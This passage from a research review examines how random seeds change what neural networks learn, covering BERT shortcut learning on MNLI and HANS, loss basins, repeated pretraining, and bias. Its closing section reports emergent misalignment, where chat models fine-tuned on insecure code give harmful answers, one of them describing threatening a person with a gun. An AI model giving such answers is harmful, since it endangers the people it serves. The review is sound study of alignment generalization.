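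The existing data could partly settle this by showing what the agents did in cases where the forecast was close to 50%. If most of them chose each object about half the time, indifference is the better explanation. If many had firm preferences, either the seed determined them or the method missed a regular effect of training, and only retraining with new seeds would show which.

The same uncertainty affects plans to extend the method to language models. *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a research agenda based on the maze study, assumes that information about training is enough to predict how a model's values develop, and says that nobody has directly demonstrated this in language models. If models trained with the same recipe learn different values depending on the seed, a forecast from the recipe alone can at best give the probability of each outcome.

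*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It trains models to follow one value at a time, measures how this changes their adherence to other values, and tries to predict these changes before training. The experiments test whether the effects hold across four base models and two training methods, one based on preferences between responses and the other on examples to imitate. Testing whether the effects also hold across seeds would require retraining the same base model with new seeds.

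## One hundred copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data

Retraining a language model with many different seeds is practical when each run is short. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) used BERT, an early language model from Google that had already learned from a large body of text (pretraining). They gave it a shorter second round of training on one task (fine-tuning) 100 times, each time starting from the same pretrained weights but with a new seed. The 100 models did almost equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on one simple kind of sentence pair ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

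### A shortcut that is usually right

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and answers whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training examples came from MNLI, a public collection of about 390,000 such pairs.

A word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for some of these pairs. A model that follows it predicts "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the two sentences contain the same words, so the model gets this pair wrong.

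Training on MNLI does little to discourage the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted the training pairs with complete overlap. The first sentence implied the second in 2,139 of them, contradicted it in 172 and did neither in 69. The shortcut is therefore right about 90% of the time when it applies, and it fails on only 241 pairs, or 0.06% of the collection. Much as with the agent that gathered shields, the training data can in principle separate the shortcut from the intended rule, but following the shortcut causes very few training errors.

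Models trained on MNLI do learn such shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI. They had other language models propose surface patterns, then edit those patterns out of the sentences without changing the correct answer. For nine of ten patterns, the edits made BERT less likely to give the answer that tends to accompany the pattern. The results confirmed that BERT relies on word overlap and negation.

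### What varied between the runs

McCoy and colleagues put a small classifier on top of BERT to turn its output into one of the three answers. Each run went through the training data three times and adjusted the weights of both parts. The runs differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. The vast majority of the initial weights belonged to BERT and were the same every time. The researchers conjecture that models might vary even more if pretraining were also repeated.

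On MNLI sentence pairs held out from training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made many of the same mistakes. On average, two of the models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the sentence pairs, whereas two models this accurate would agree on only about 72% if their errors were unrelated. In one example that all 100 got wrong, the first sentence says that a man leaves one animal behind and borrows another, and the second sentence swaps the animals' names.

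The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. They merged "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer, "does not imply", so guessing would score 50%. In half of the 30 HANS categories, the first sentence implies the second, so the shortcuts give the right answer. The models' scores varied little in those categories, with a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points in each. Scores varied most on pairs with complete word overlap but no implication.

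| Kind of pair | Example with no implication | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
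| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A model that scores 0% on swapped pairs accepts every one of them, as a model following the shortcut would. The best model rejected about two thirds. Every model still accepted at least 93% of the overlapping pairs in which the implication holds, so the best model can't just have been answering "does not imply" more often on all pairs.

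Most models fell between the extremes. Across all five kinds of pair, the mean was 28% and the standard deviation was 12 points, so the seed mostly changed how often a model followed the shortcut. The six-layer models of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, mostly followed one rule or the other completely.

Accuracy varied much less in most of the 30 categories than in the first four rows of the table. Outside those rows, it varied most, from 14% to 70%, on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

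Some results were consistent across models but wrong. Every model accepted at least 96% of the false implications in the passive sentences, so another seed would be very unlikely to help.

### Two rules for forming a question

MNLI's ambiguity was unintended, but an earlier experiment made its training data ambiguous on purpose. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions, the task that Zhao and colleagues later used. The training questions fitted both the first-verb rule and the correct main-clause rule. The test used sentences such as "My walrus that will eat can giggle", which the first-verb rule turns into a question starting with "will" and the main-clause rule into one starting with "can".

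The researchers tested six designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a sentence one word at a time. They trained each design on two artificial fragments of English, using 100 random initializations for each fragment, for a total of 1,200 networks. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) moved the first verb nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers added attention, which lets a network look back at its earlier processing steps, GRUs mostly moved the main-clause verb, though individual networks varied considerably. Most networks of another design, the LSTM with attention, moved the first verb, but one moved the main-clause verb almost every time.

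The recipe therefore determined which rule the plain GRU learned, but changing the seed could reverse the rule learned by the LSTM with attention. In the BERT paper, McCoy and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Noah Weber and colleagues, who trained 50 networks to replace symbols. All 50 scored above 99% on ordinary test data, but on the most variable out-of-distribution test their accuracy ranged from close to 0% to over 90%.

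In one of the two fragments, verbs agreed with their subjects ("the walrus does", "the walruses do"), which is a clue to sentence structure. All six designs were more likely to choose the main-clause verb after learning that fragment. But these results cover only the first word of each question. Even the best design produced the whole question correctly only about 13% of the time, so a network that chose the right verb had not necessarily learned the full rule.

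### Basins in the loss surface

McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT's variation comes from the shape of the loss surface, where each location is a setting of the network's weights and the height is the loss there. Training moves downhill and tends to stop near a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads up. McCoy and colleagues think the surface has many local minima that are "equally attractive" to the model, so the initial weights and the order of the examples easily change which one training reaches.

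Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this idea with the same 100 models. They asked whether models that generalize differently lie in separate basins. A basin here is a region of low loss in which a straight line between any two models crosses no ridge. (The basins of attraction discussed earlier were sets of starting points.)

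The test for a shared basin is linear interpolation. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two trained models, the researchers form the mixtures

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

for values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and measure each mixture's loss L on ordinary MNLI pairs. The barrier is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

along the line. For example, if both models have a loss of 0.4 and the half-and-half mixture has the highest loss, 0.7, the barrier is 0.3. This calculation can miss a ridge that lies between two dips, because the ridge may be no higher than the ends of the line. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which they call the convexity gap.

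They first compared the five models that did best on overlapping pairs with the five that did worst. Lines between models in the same group were mostly free of large barriers, but the loss rose clearly on lines between models in different groups. They then sorted all 100 models by their convexity gaps and found one cluster of 88 and another of 12. The larger cluster averaged 30.1% on overlapping pairs with no implication, and the smaller one averaged 9.6%.

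The models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger one were more sensitive to grammar, but this led many of them to a different shortcut, assuming that any complete clause in the first sentence is true. By that shortcut, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept. Neither cluster therefore corresponds to the intended rule.

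Models in the same basin can still differ a great deal in accuracy, with a standard deviation of 11.0 points within the larger cluster and 3.3 within the smaller one. Based on these figures and the two averages, cluster membership accounts for about 29% of the variance among the 100 models. A finer measure, based on how close a model lies to the centre of each cluster, explained more of the variance, and its correlation with accuracy was stronger than 0.65.

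The minima are not quite equally good, and they may not be separate. The smaller cluster was slightly worse on ordinary MNLI pairs too, at 83.9% against 84.4%, a clear difference given how little the scores vary. Straight lines between the clusters cross a ridge of higher loss, but Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths along which the loss stayed nearly constant. The good solutions may therefore form one winding valley. The seed can still determine where in the valley a run stops, just as it determined which of the equally good pairs of contributions training reached in the toy model.

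More training doesn't necessarily move a model into the other basin. Juneja and colleagues followed BERT models as they learned to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the edge of the smaller cluster sometimes drifted towards the larger one, while those near its centre moved further in. A model's final cluster may be predictable before training ends. On this task, however, the clusters differed by only about one point on the out-of-distribution test, so predicting a model's cluster would reveal little about its behaviour.

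The classifier's random initialization seems to contribute to the split. When the researchers trained the classifier alone before adjusting the rest of the network, the distinct clusters largely disappeared. With BERT's weights frozen, the classifier's loss has no separate basins, so each run should begin the main fine-tuning from similar weights.

### When only the order of the examples changes

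An experiment on images suggests that the order of the examples alone can be enough. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained networks to tell whether two objects in an image were identical. They trained each network on one kind of object and tested it on others. A vision transformer trained on random squiggles did best, with a median accuracy above 95% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects.

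They ran this recipe with five seeds and reported that the runs differed only in how the training images were grouped into batches. Four runs generalized almost perfectly, but one did substantially worse on all three new kinds of object. A convolutional network trained on handwritten characters had a similar gap, with two of its five runs doing worse. These two recipes had the best median results, but a median over five runs doesn't reveal one or two failures.

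One failure in five runs shows that such failures occur, but it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The result also rules out the explanation that seeds mattered in the BERT experiment only because they changed the initial weights of a new classifier.

### Stronger biases and larger models

McCoy and colleagues propose two ways to make runs agree. One is to use models with stronger inductive biases, which would favour some minima over others. They point out that people arrive at similar grammars despite hearing very different sentences as children. The other way is to train on data that covers more grammatical constructions, so that fewer minima fail to account for some of them.

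A stronger bias helps only if it favours the right rule. The plain GRUs learned the same wrong rule for forming questions, and all 100 BERT models learned the same wrong reading of passives.

Larger models rely less on the shortcuts. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) compared different sizes of BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI. The "large" versions did consistently better on HANS than the "base" versions, though going from the tiny to the medium BERT made no difference. Size is not the only factor, since Juneja and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, did much better on overlapping pairs and showed no clear clusters.

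Even a much larger model can learn the shortcut if the shortcut works on the training data. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, on artificial pairs in which complete overlap always meant implication. Its accuracy on overlapping pairs with no implication fell towards zero.

In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), Mueller, Webson and colleagues tested still larger models without fine-tuning them, by putting eight solved MNLI examples in the prompt. Averaged over the three kinds of shortcut in HANS, GPT-4 was right on 64% of the pairs with no implication and Llama 2 on 68%, compared with about 15% for the 100 BERT models. Both accepted at least 94% of the true implications. They tested only one copy of each model, so we can't tell whether retraining would change the scores, and these 2023 models are far behind current ones.

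Model size did not predict the ranking. Flan-PaLM, with 540 billion weights, scored 39%, while CodeLlama, with 34 billion, scored 69%. Asking a model to reason in words before answering often made it more likely to accept a false implication, and GPT-4's score fell from 64% to 58% and Llama 2's from 68% to 51%.

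## Language models pretrained many times from different seeds

The 100 BERT models all started from the same pretrained weights, so they can't show what a new pretraining seed would change. Repeating pretraining takes far more compute than repeating fine-tuning, and researchers have mostly done it with small models.

A new pretraining seed could change how well a model does a task (its skill), the internal activity from which it computes its answers (its representation), or which of several workable rules or answers it favours (its preference). Only a difference in preference resembles the difference among the maze agents, which competently went to different objects. Most of the experiments with repeated pretraining measured skill or representation instead.

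### A world of 5,175 cities

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The runs differed only in the initial weights and the order of the data. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 real cities, and each statement gave the result of one of seven geometric tasks. A typical line gives the distance between cities 6400 and 8995 as 728. The cities' coordinates never appear in the text, so a model has to infer something like a map from the relations.

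Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the other two. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside it. The test combined cities from both groups, and Yang and Park call accuracy on this test generalization.

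The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but generalization scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Models whose pretraining never linked the Americas to the rest of the world reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization. By that standard, 216 of the 278 runs failed. Only 15 reached 0.30, and three of those reached 0.40.

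### Why the loss did not reveal the good runs

Runs with a lower pretraining loss generalized somewhat better. The correlation was −0.41, so loss accounted for about 17% of the variation. Low loss is little help in finding a rare good run, though. Two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss reached 0.30, compared with the one or two expected among 27 runs picked at random.

Small differences in loss don't explain the spread either. For 266 of the seeds, Yang and Park went back to the point in pretraining where the loss first reached about 0.960 and fine-tuned from there. Generalization scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. These scores correlated at 0.84 with those of the finished models, so much of the difference between seeds was already present by then.

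The loss measures how well a model predicts the pretraining text. Many different internal maps can apparently support nearly the same predictions, and performance on the new task depends on properties of the map that barely affect the loss.

Accuracy on questions of the kind used in fine-tuning also predicted generalization poorly. The median run reached 0.89, and runs that never generalized did as well on these questions as runs that did. Yang and Park found that models with an unsuitable representation learned the fine-tuning examples by reshaping it. With a penalty for changing the representation, these models could no longer fit the examples. Accuracy on the familiar questions then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with generalization rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

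Yang and Park found that the best early sign of a good run was how well a linear formula could read the correct angle from the pretrained model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Even so, the 27 models with the best readouts included only 7 of the 15 good runs. Measures of the map's overall shape predicted almost nothing, and Yang and Park acknowledge that they don't know which property makes a representation good.

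### Initial weights and data order

The pretraining seed affected generalization much more than the fine-tuning seed did. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, it accounted for 74% of the variance in generalization. Models near the threshold were less predictable, and one had scores ranging from 0.09 to 0.31 across fourteen fine-tuning seeds.

To find out which part of the pretraining seed was responsible, Yang and Park did 90 new pretraining runs, pairing the initial weights of each of ten original runs with the data order of every other. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The initial weights of the best original run averaged only 0.15 with new data orders, and its data order averaged only 0.18 with new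 initial weights. The best new pairing scored 0.36, higher than the two runs it came from, which had scored 0.30 and 0.25.

Yang and Park conclude that a good result depends on the combination of initial weights and data order. But they trained each pairing only once, so the outcome may be so sensitive that any change produces a new random result. Either way, a developer couldn't reuse initial weights that had worked well and expect them to work again with the data in a different order. In the toy model of competing features, by contrast, the starting values alone determined which feature won.

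### Moving a representation from one run to another

The evidence so far shows only that representation and generalization are correlated. To test whether the representation affects generalization, Yang and Park ran a separate version of the experiment in which they added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Generalization rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so the gain came from the correct geometry and not from having an extra label for each city.

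They then used distillation, which trains one model (the recipient) to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was one of the three best runs and the recipients were two that had failed. During a further period of pretraining, and again during fine-tuning, the recipient's loss included the term

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activity after the fifth of the network's six layers, x is the text, and θ and θ_teacher are the two models' weights. The term shrinks as the recipient's internal activity comes to match the teacher's.

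Generalization in the two recipients rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training that instead pulled them towards their own earlier activity left them below the threshold, so the extra training did not cause the rise. Yang and Park also trained the recipients to copy the teacher's behaviour by matching its next-character predictions. Agreement on the most likely character rose from 81% to 83–84%, but generalization stayed at 0.07.

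Distillation could supply a connection missing from pretraining. A model that had never seen the Americas related to the rest of the world reached 0.32 when distilled from a teacher that had seen those relations. Giving such models the missing relations after pretraining did not help, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold.

These experiments are good evidence that the representation affects what fine-tuning achieves, but the effect is partial. The recipients stayed well below their teacher. Without a continued pull towards the teacher during fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 before falling to 0.13 and the other reached only 0.10, so some of the benefit came from that pull rather than from a better starting point.

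Across 274 teachers, the recipient's score rose with the score the teacher itself reached when fine-tuned with a penalty on changing its representation (a correlation of 0.70). In a smaller comparison, the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning did not predict the recipient's score (−0.21). A pretrained model can thus have a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning damages, so its final score reflects both the quality of the representation and the damage.

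### A partial replication in Pythia

Pythia is a family of openly released language models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated the pretraining with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of ten runs per size including the original.

Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten runs with 160 million weights and the ten with 410 million on facts about invented people. The text included which city each of 400 people lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included the question of which country they lived in, with the answer. Yang and Park then tested the models on this question for the other 160 people, so a model had to combine two facts that it had only seen separately. Guessing would score 0.05. The smaller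 models scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54.

These ranges are much narrower than the sevenfold range in the city experiment. Each model had only one fine-tuning seed, so some of the spread may not come from pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten larger models had sudden spikes in the loss during pretraining and lower accuracy afterwards. Those two models may have widened the range.

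The distillation result did carry over. When Yang and Park pulled the activity in the tenth layer (of 12) of the worst smaller model towards that of a better run, its score rose from 0.22 to 0.40. In a control where they pulled it towards the model's own earlier activity, the score rose only to 0.26. In the larger models, distillation at layers 20 and 22 (of 24) clearly beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings, but distillation in early layers added nothing. One teacher scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, yet the models distilled from it scored higher, which again suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always make use of a good representation.

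Yang and Park did not repeat the grid of initial weights and data orders in Pythia. Others could begin to do so, because EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has released versions of the 160-million-parameter model that differ only in their initial weights.

### Two clusters behind a sudden jump

In the city experiment, most runs scored near the bottom and a few did much better. On other tasks, the runs separate into two groups. Zhao and colleagues found this with small transformers that learned to add. They trained each model size with 200 seeds on numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse with markers for each digit's position, and tested the models on 40-digit numbers.

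The smallest models all failed. Once a model had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer in a six-layer network, the results split into a low cluster and a high one. As models grew further, the share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those runs, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

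Suppose, for example, that a failed run scores 0% and a successful one 80%, and that the chance of success is 30% at one model size and 60% at the next size up. Average accuracy then rises from 24% to 48%, but the most common result goes from 0% to 80%. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of seeing accuracy jump from 0% to 80%, and a 12% chance (0.3 × 0.4) of seeing it fall from 80% to 0%, which would suggest that larger models are worse.

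This matters for the debate about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Sceptics argue that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, in which a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the largest loss on any single digit, which changes smoothly, and the results still formed two clusters. A single series of models can thus show a real jump even though the probability that a seed succeeds changes only gradually with size. There is also a size below which no seed succeeds in these experiments.

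Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, showed a similar pattern. The researchers replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, using 80 seeds, and continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, runs of the model with half a billion weights split into some that scored near 0%, because they never learned the answer format, and others that scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around 25% or more at that proportion, but its runs split in the same way when the mix contained fewer questions. These runs shared almost all their pretrained weights, so they are weaker evidence about repeated pretraining than the addition models.

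### Whether size removes the variation

A larger model may be past the size at which learning a given skill depends on the random seed, but this dependence doesn't fade steadily as models grow. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to count, widening the network lowered average accuracy over part of the range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

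Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured agreement more broadly, by comparing the probabilities that different Pythia runs gave to the next token. For two runs that give token *s* the probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Brown and Young also used to score their forecasts:

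Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*))

Before training, the runs make very similar predictions because they all give nearly equal probability to every token. Their predictions become even more alike over the first 256 of 143,000 steps, as the models learn how common each token is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the models begin to use the preceding text, and their predictions diverge sharply even though every run is improving. After that, runs of the larger models slowly converge again, while runs of the smallest finish about as far apart as they began.

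The largest of these models had only 410 million weights, and its runs still disagreed on some tokens. Runs converged in their predictions of common words and function words such as "the", but their predictions of rare tokens were further apart at the end of training than at the start. An average over ordinary text gives these differences little weight, but they could affect how a model responds to an unusual situation.

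Runs with similar accuracy can also give different answers to many questions. Van der Wal and colleagues describe Pythia's pretraining as largely stable because accuracy varied little between seeds, apart from the two unstable runs. But on two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25%, as it would be for four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 63% of the questions.

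They also found that simple classifiers could extract grammatical and other linguistic information from every seed's representations about equally well. This is consistent with the city experiment, where the seeds differed in how well their representations supported a new task.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each, the largest in these studies. Only the initial weights differed. The standard deviation of scores between seeds was below 1 percentage point on 11 of 13 standard tests, and the two exceptions had fewer than 200 questions each. On some tests, the models scored close to chance, so their agreement there means little. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, they averaged 70% with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points.

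Other results at similar or smaller sizes are less uniform. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy varied greatly over eight seeds in models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the data order was fixed, though HellaSwag was again relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of one recipe averaged between 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks but differed by up to 1.6 points on a grammar test. Larger models therefore seem to vary less across seeds in their typical predictions and in skills they have firmly learned, but skills near the limit of their ability can still depend on the seed.

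### What repeated pretraining shows about preferences

Larger models can differ more in their preferences. In the question-forming task described earlier, the models of Zhao and colleagues split between the two rules at six layers but not at three. The split persisted even when all the accompanying example sentences favoured the correct rule. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the maze agents, because a model that follows the wrong rule does so competently. But the models were small and learned an artificial fragment of English.

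Social bias in more ordinary language models resembles a preference, and it can also vary with the pretraining seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times and tested how the models matched pronouns to people in sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little across pretraining seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points). They also measured how closely each model's gender associations for occupations matched American employment statistics, and this correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining seeds. Some of the variation came from the small classifiers trained on top of each model, but much of it came from pretraining.

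A correlation over 60 occupations has a standard error of about 0.11 when its value is near the average of 0.42, so noise could account for a good part of the range across seeds, though probably not all of it. When Sellam and colleagues continued the pretraining on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns, the average correlation fell to 0.26, but the seeds still ranged from about 0.0 to 0.4.

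Noise is a more serious problem in a newer study, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It tested the ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights on pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. On two collections of such pairs, the overall scores had standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points across runs, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19.4 points between runs.

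That category contains only several dozen pairs. With 70 pairs, the scores of ten equally biased models whose choices varied independently would typically span about 18 points by chance, so the large difference may not reflect a lasting difference between the models. Yahia and colleagues also found that the least biased seeds on one collection were not the least biased on the other. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise attribute the spread in their gender-bias scores to unreliable tests. The same uncertainty applies to fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), scores for human-like reasoning biases varied somewhat more across three fine-tuning seeds than scores on a knowledge test did.

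A stereotype score is also a poor measure of a goal, because it shows which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, while a goal would have to show up in what the model does across many situations. The city experiment is no better as a measure, because its failed runs gave wrong angles and didn't competently pursue another target. But it does show that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can respond very differently to the same later training. If training a chat model to follow certain values depends similarly on its representation, those values could generalize differently from one pretraining seed to another.

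Preferences can carry over from pretraining into later stages of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models, which score a chat model's responses during training. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words associated with communion, or connection with others. The pretrained models they were built on had the same preferences. But Llama and Gemma differ in their data and design as well as their seeds, so the comparison can't show whether changing the seed alone would produce such a difference.

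## Chat models whose harmful behaviour depends on the seed

Developers rarely pretrain the same chat model twice, but many people fine-tune chat models, and each fine-tuning run has its own seed. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in general. After they trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a useful test of seed dependence because a model that stays harmless outside of coding and one that doesn't may both fit the insecure code examples well.

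### Twelve open models and two seeds

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 openly available models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code. They also trained each model on secure code, to separate the effect of the code's security flaws from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Each run trained a small set of added weights on 5,400 examples in 43 steps. They used seeds 100 and 200, but one model has no result for seed 200.

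The models then completed each of 240 sentences three times. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned with human values.

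The alignment gap is the average score after secure code minus the average score after insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein count a positive gap as emergent misalignment if it is statistically significant, meaning that two equally aligned models would show a gap this large less than 5% of the time. They call the effect consistent if the gap is significant with both seeds.

Only 2 of the 12 models met that standard. Three others had a significant gap with seed 200 but not with seed 100. The effect would have appeared in 2 of 12 models with seed 100 alone and in 5 of 11 with seed 200 alone. The table shows these five models and one that the researchers count as unaffected.

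| Model | Weights (billions) | Gap, seed 100 | Gap, seed 200 | Last checkpoint without a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) | Step 8 with both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) | Step 24 (seed 100), step 12 (seed 200) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | Step 28 (seed 200) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | Step 36 (seed 200) |
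| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | Step 32 (seed 200) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | |

### Whether the two seeds really differ

A gap that is significant with one seed but not the other doesn't show that the seeds differ. If the gap were equally large with every seed but had only a 50% chance of reaching significance in any one run, half of such models would show a significant gap with exactly one of two seeds.

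The gaps and p-values together imply the size of the sampling error, which allows a rough check of whether chance could explain the differences between seeds. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 1.34 and 2.29 about half the time. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed the threshold with seed 100, and chance would produce a difference as large as the one between its two gaps about one time in seven. For Qwen3-30B-Base, the figure is somewhat under one in ten.

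The clearest difference is in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the models without the effect. With seed 100, training on insecure code left it slightly less aligned than training on secure code did, and with seed 200 slightly more aligned. A difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in 200, but with 11 models there is about a 5% chance of seeing at least one. Even this difference is small on a 10-point scale. It could also come from the models trained on secure code, since their seed changed too.

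"Only 2 of 12" is therefore weaker evidence of seed dependence than it sounds. It mostly shows that the effect is often too small for a test of this size to detect reliably.

### Model size and training length

Larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67 over 13 models including GPT-4o. Only models with more than 200 billion weights showed the effect consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation depends heavily on a few very large models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link with size. The model that changed most had 14 billion weights. However, their largest had 70 billion, so they could not test what happens above 200 billion.

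Training length may better explain why results appeared to differ between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein tested each model about eight times during training and looked for the last checkpoint without a significant gap. At that checkpoint, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. They conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has nearly learned the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it.

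The gap became significant well before the end of training in the two consistent models, but only after step 28 or later in the three inconsistent ones. A seed that delayed the change by ten steps would not have altered DeepSeek-V3.1's final classification, but it could have moved the change in Llama-3.1-70B past the end of the run. Extending the seed-100 runs would show whether those models were unaffected or just slower. The late onset could also reflect a weak effect that takes longer to become detectable.

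The seed also affected which checkpoints were safe to use. With seed 100, Qwen3-235B tested as safe at step 24, but with seed 200 the last safe checkpoint was step 12, when the model had learned only 75% of the task.

The truthfulness results are stronger evidence that seeds can differ. Schreiber and Goldstein measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four models became significantly less truthful with both seeds, and five did so with only one. These counts have the same threshold problem, but the order of events also differed between seeds. With seed 200, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the coding task before its truthfulness declined for good. With seed 100, its truthfulness declined from step 12, before it had made measurable progress on the task, and was significantly lower at every later checkpoint. Early stopping would therefore have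 worked only with seed 200. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed the same contrast with the seeds reversed.

The differences between models largely disappeared when the training data pushed more strongly toward misalignment. After fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly less aligned. The test sentences also concern harm and safety, so the medical data are more directly related to them than code is. This result resembles the toy model of competing features, in which the starting point stopped mattering once one feature was much stronger than the other.

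### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

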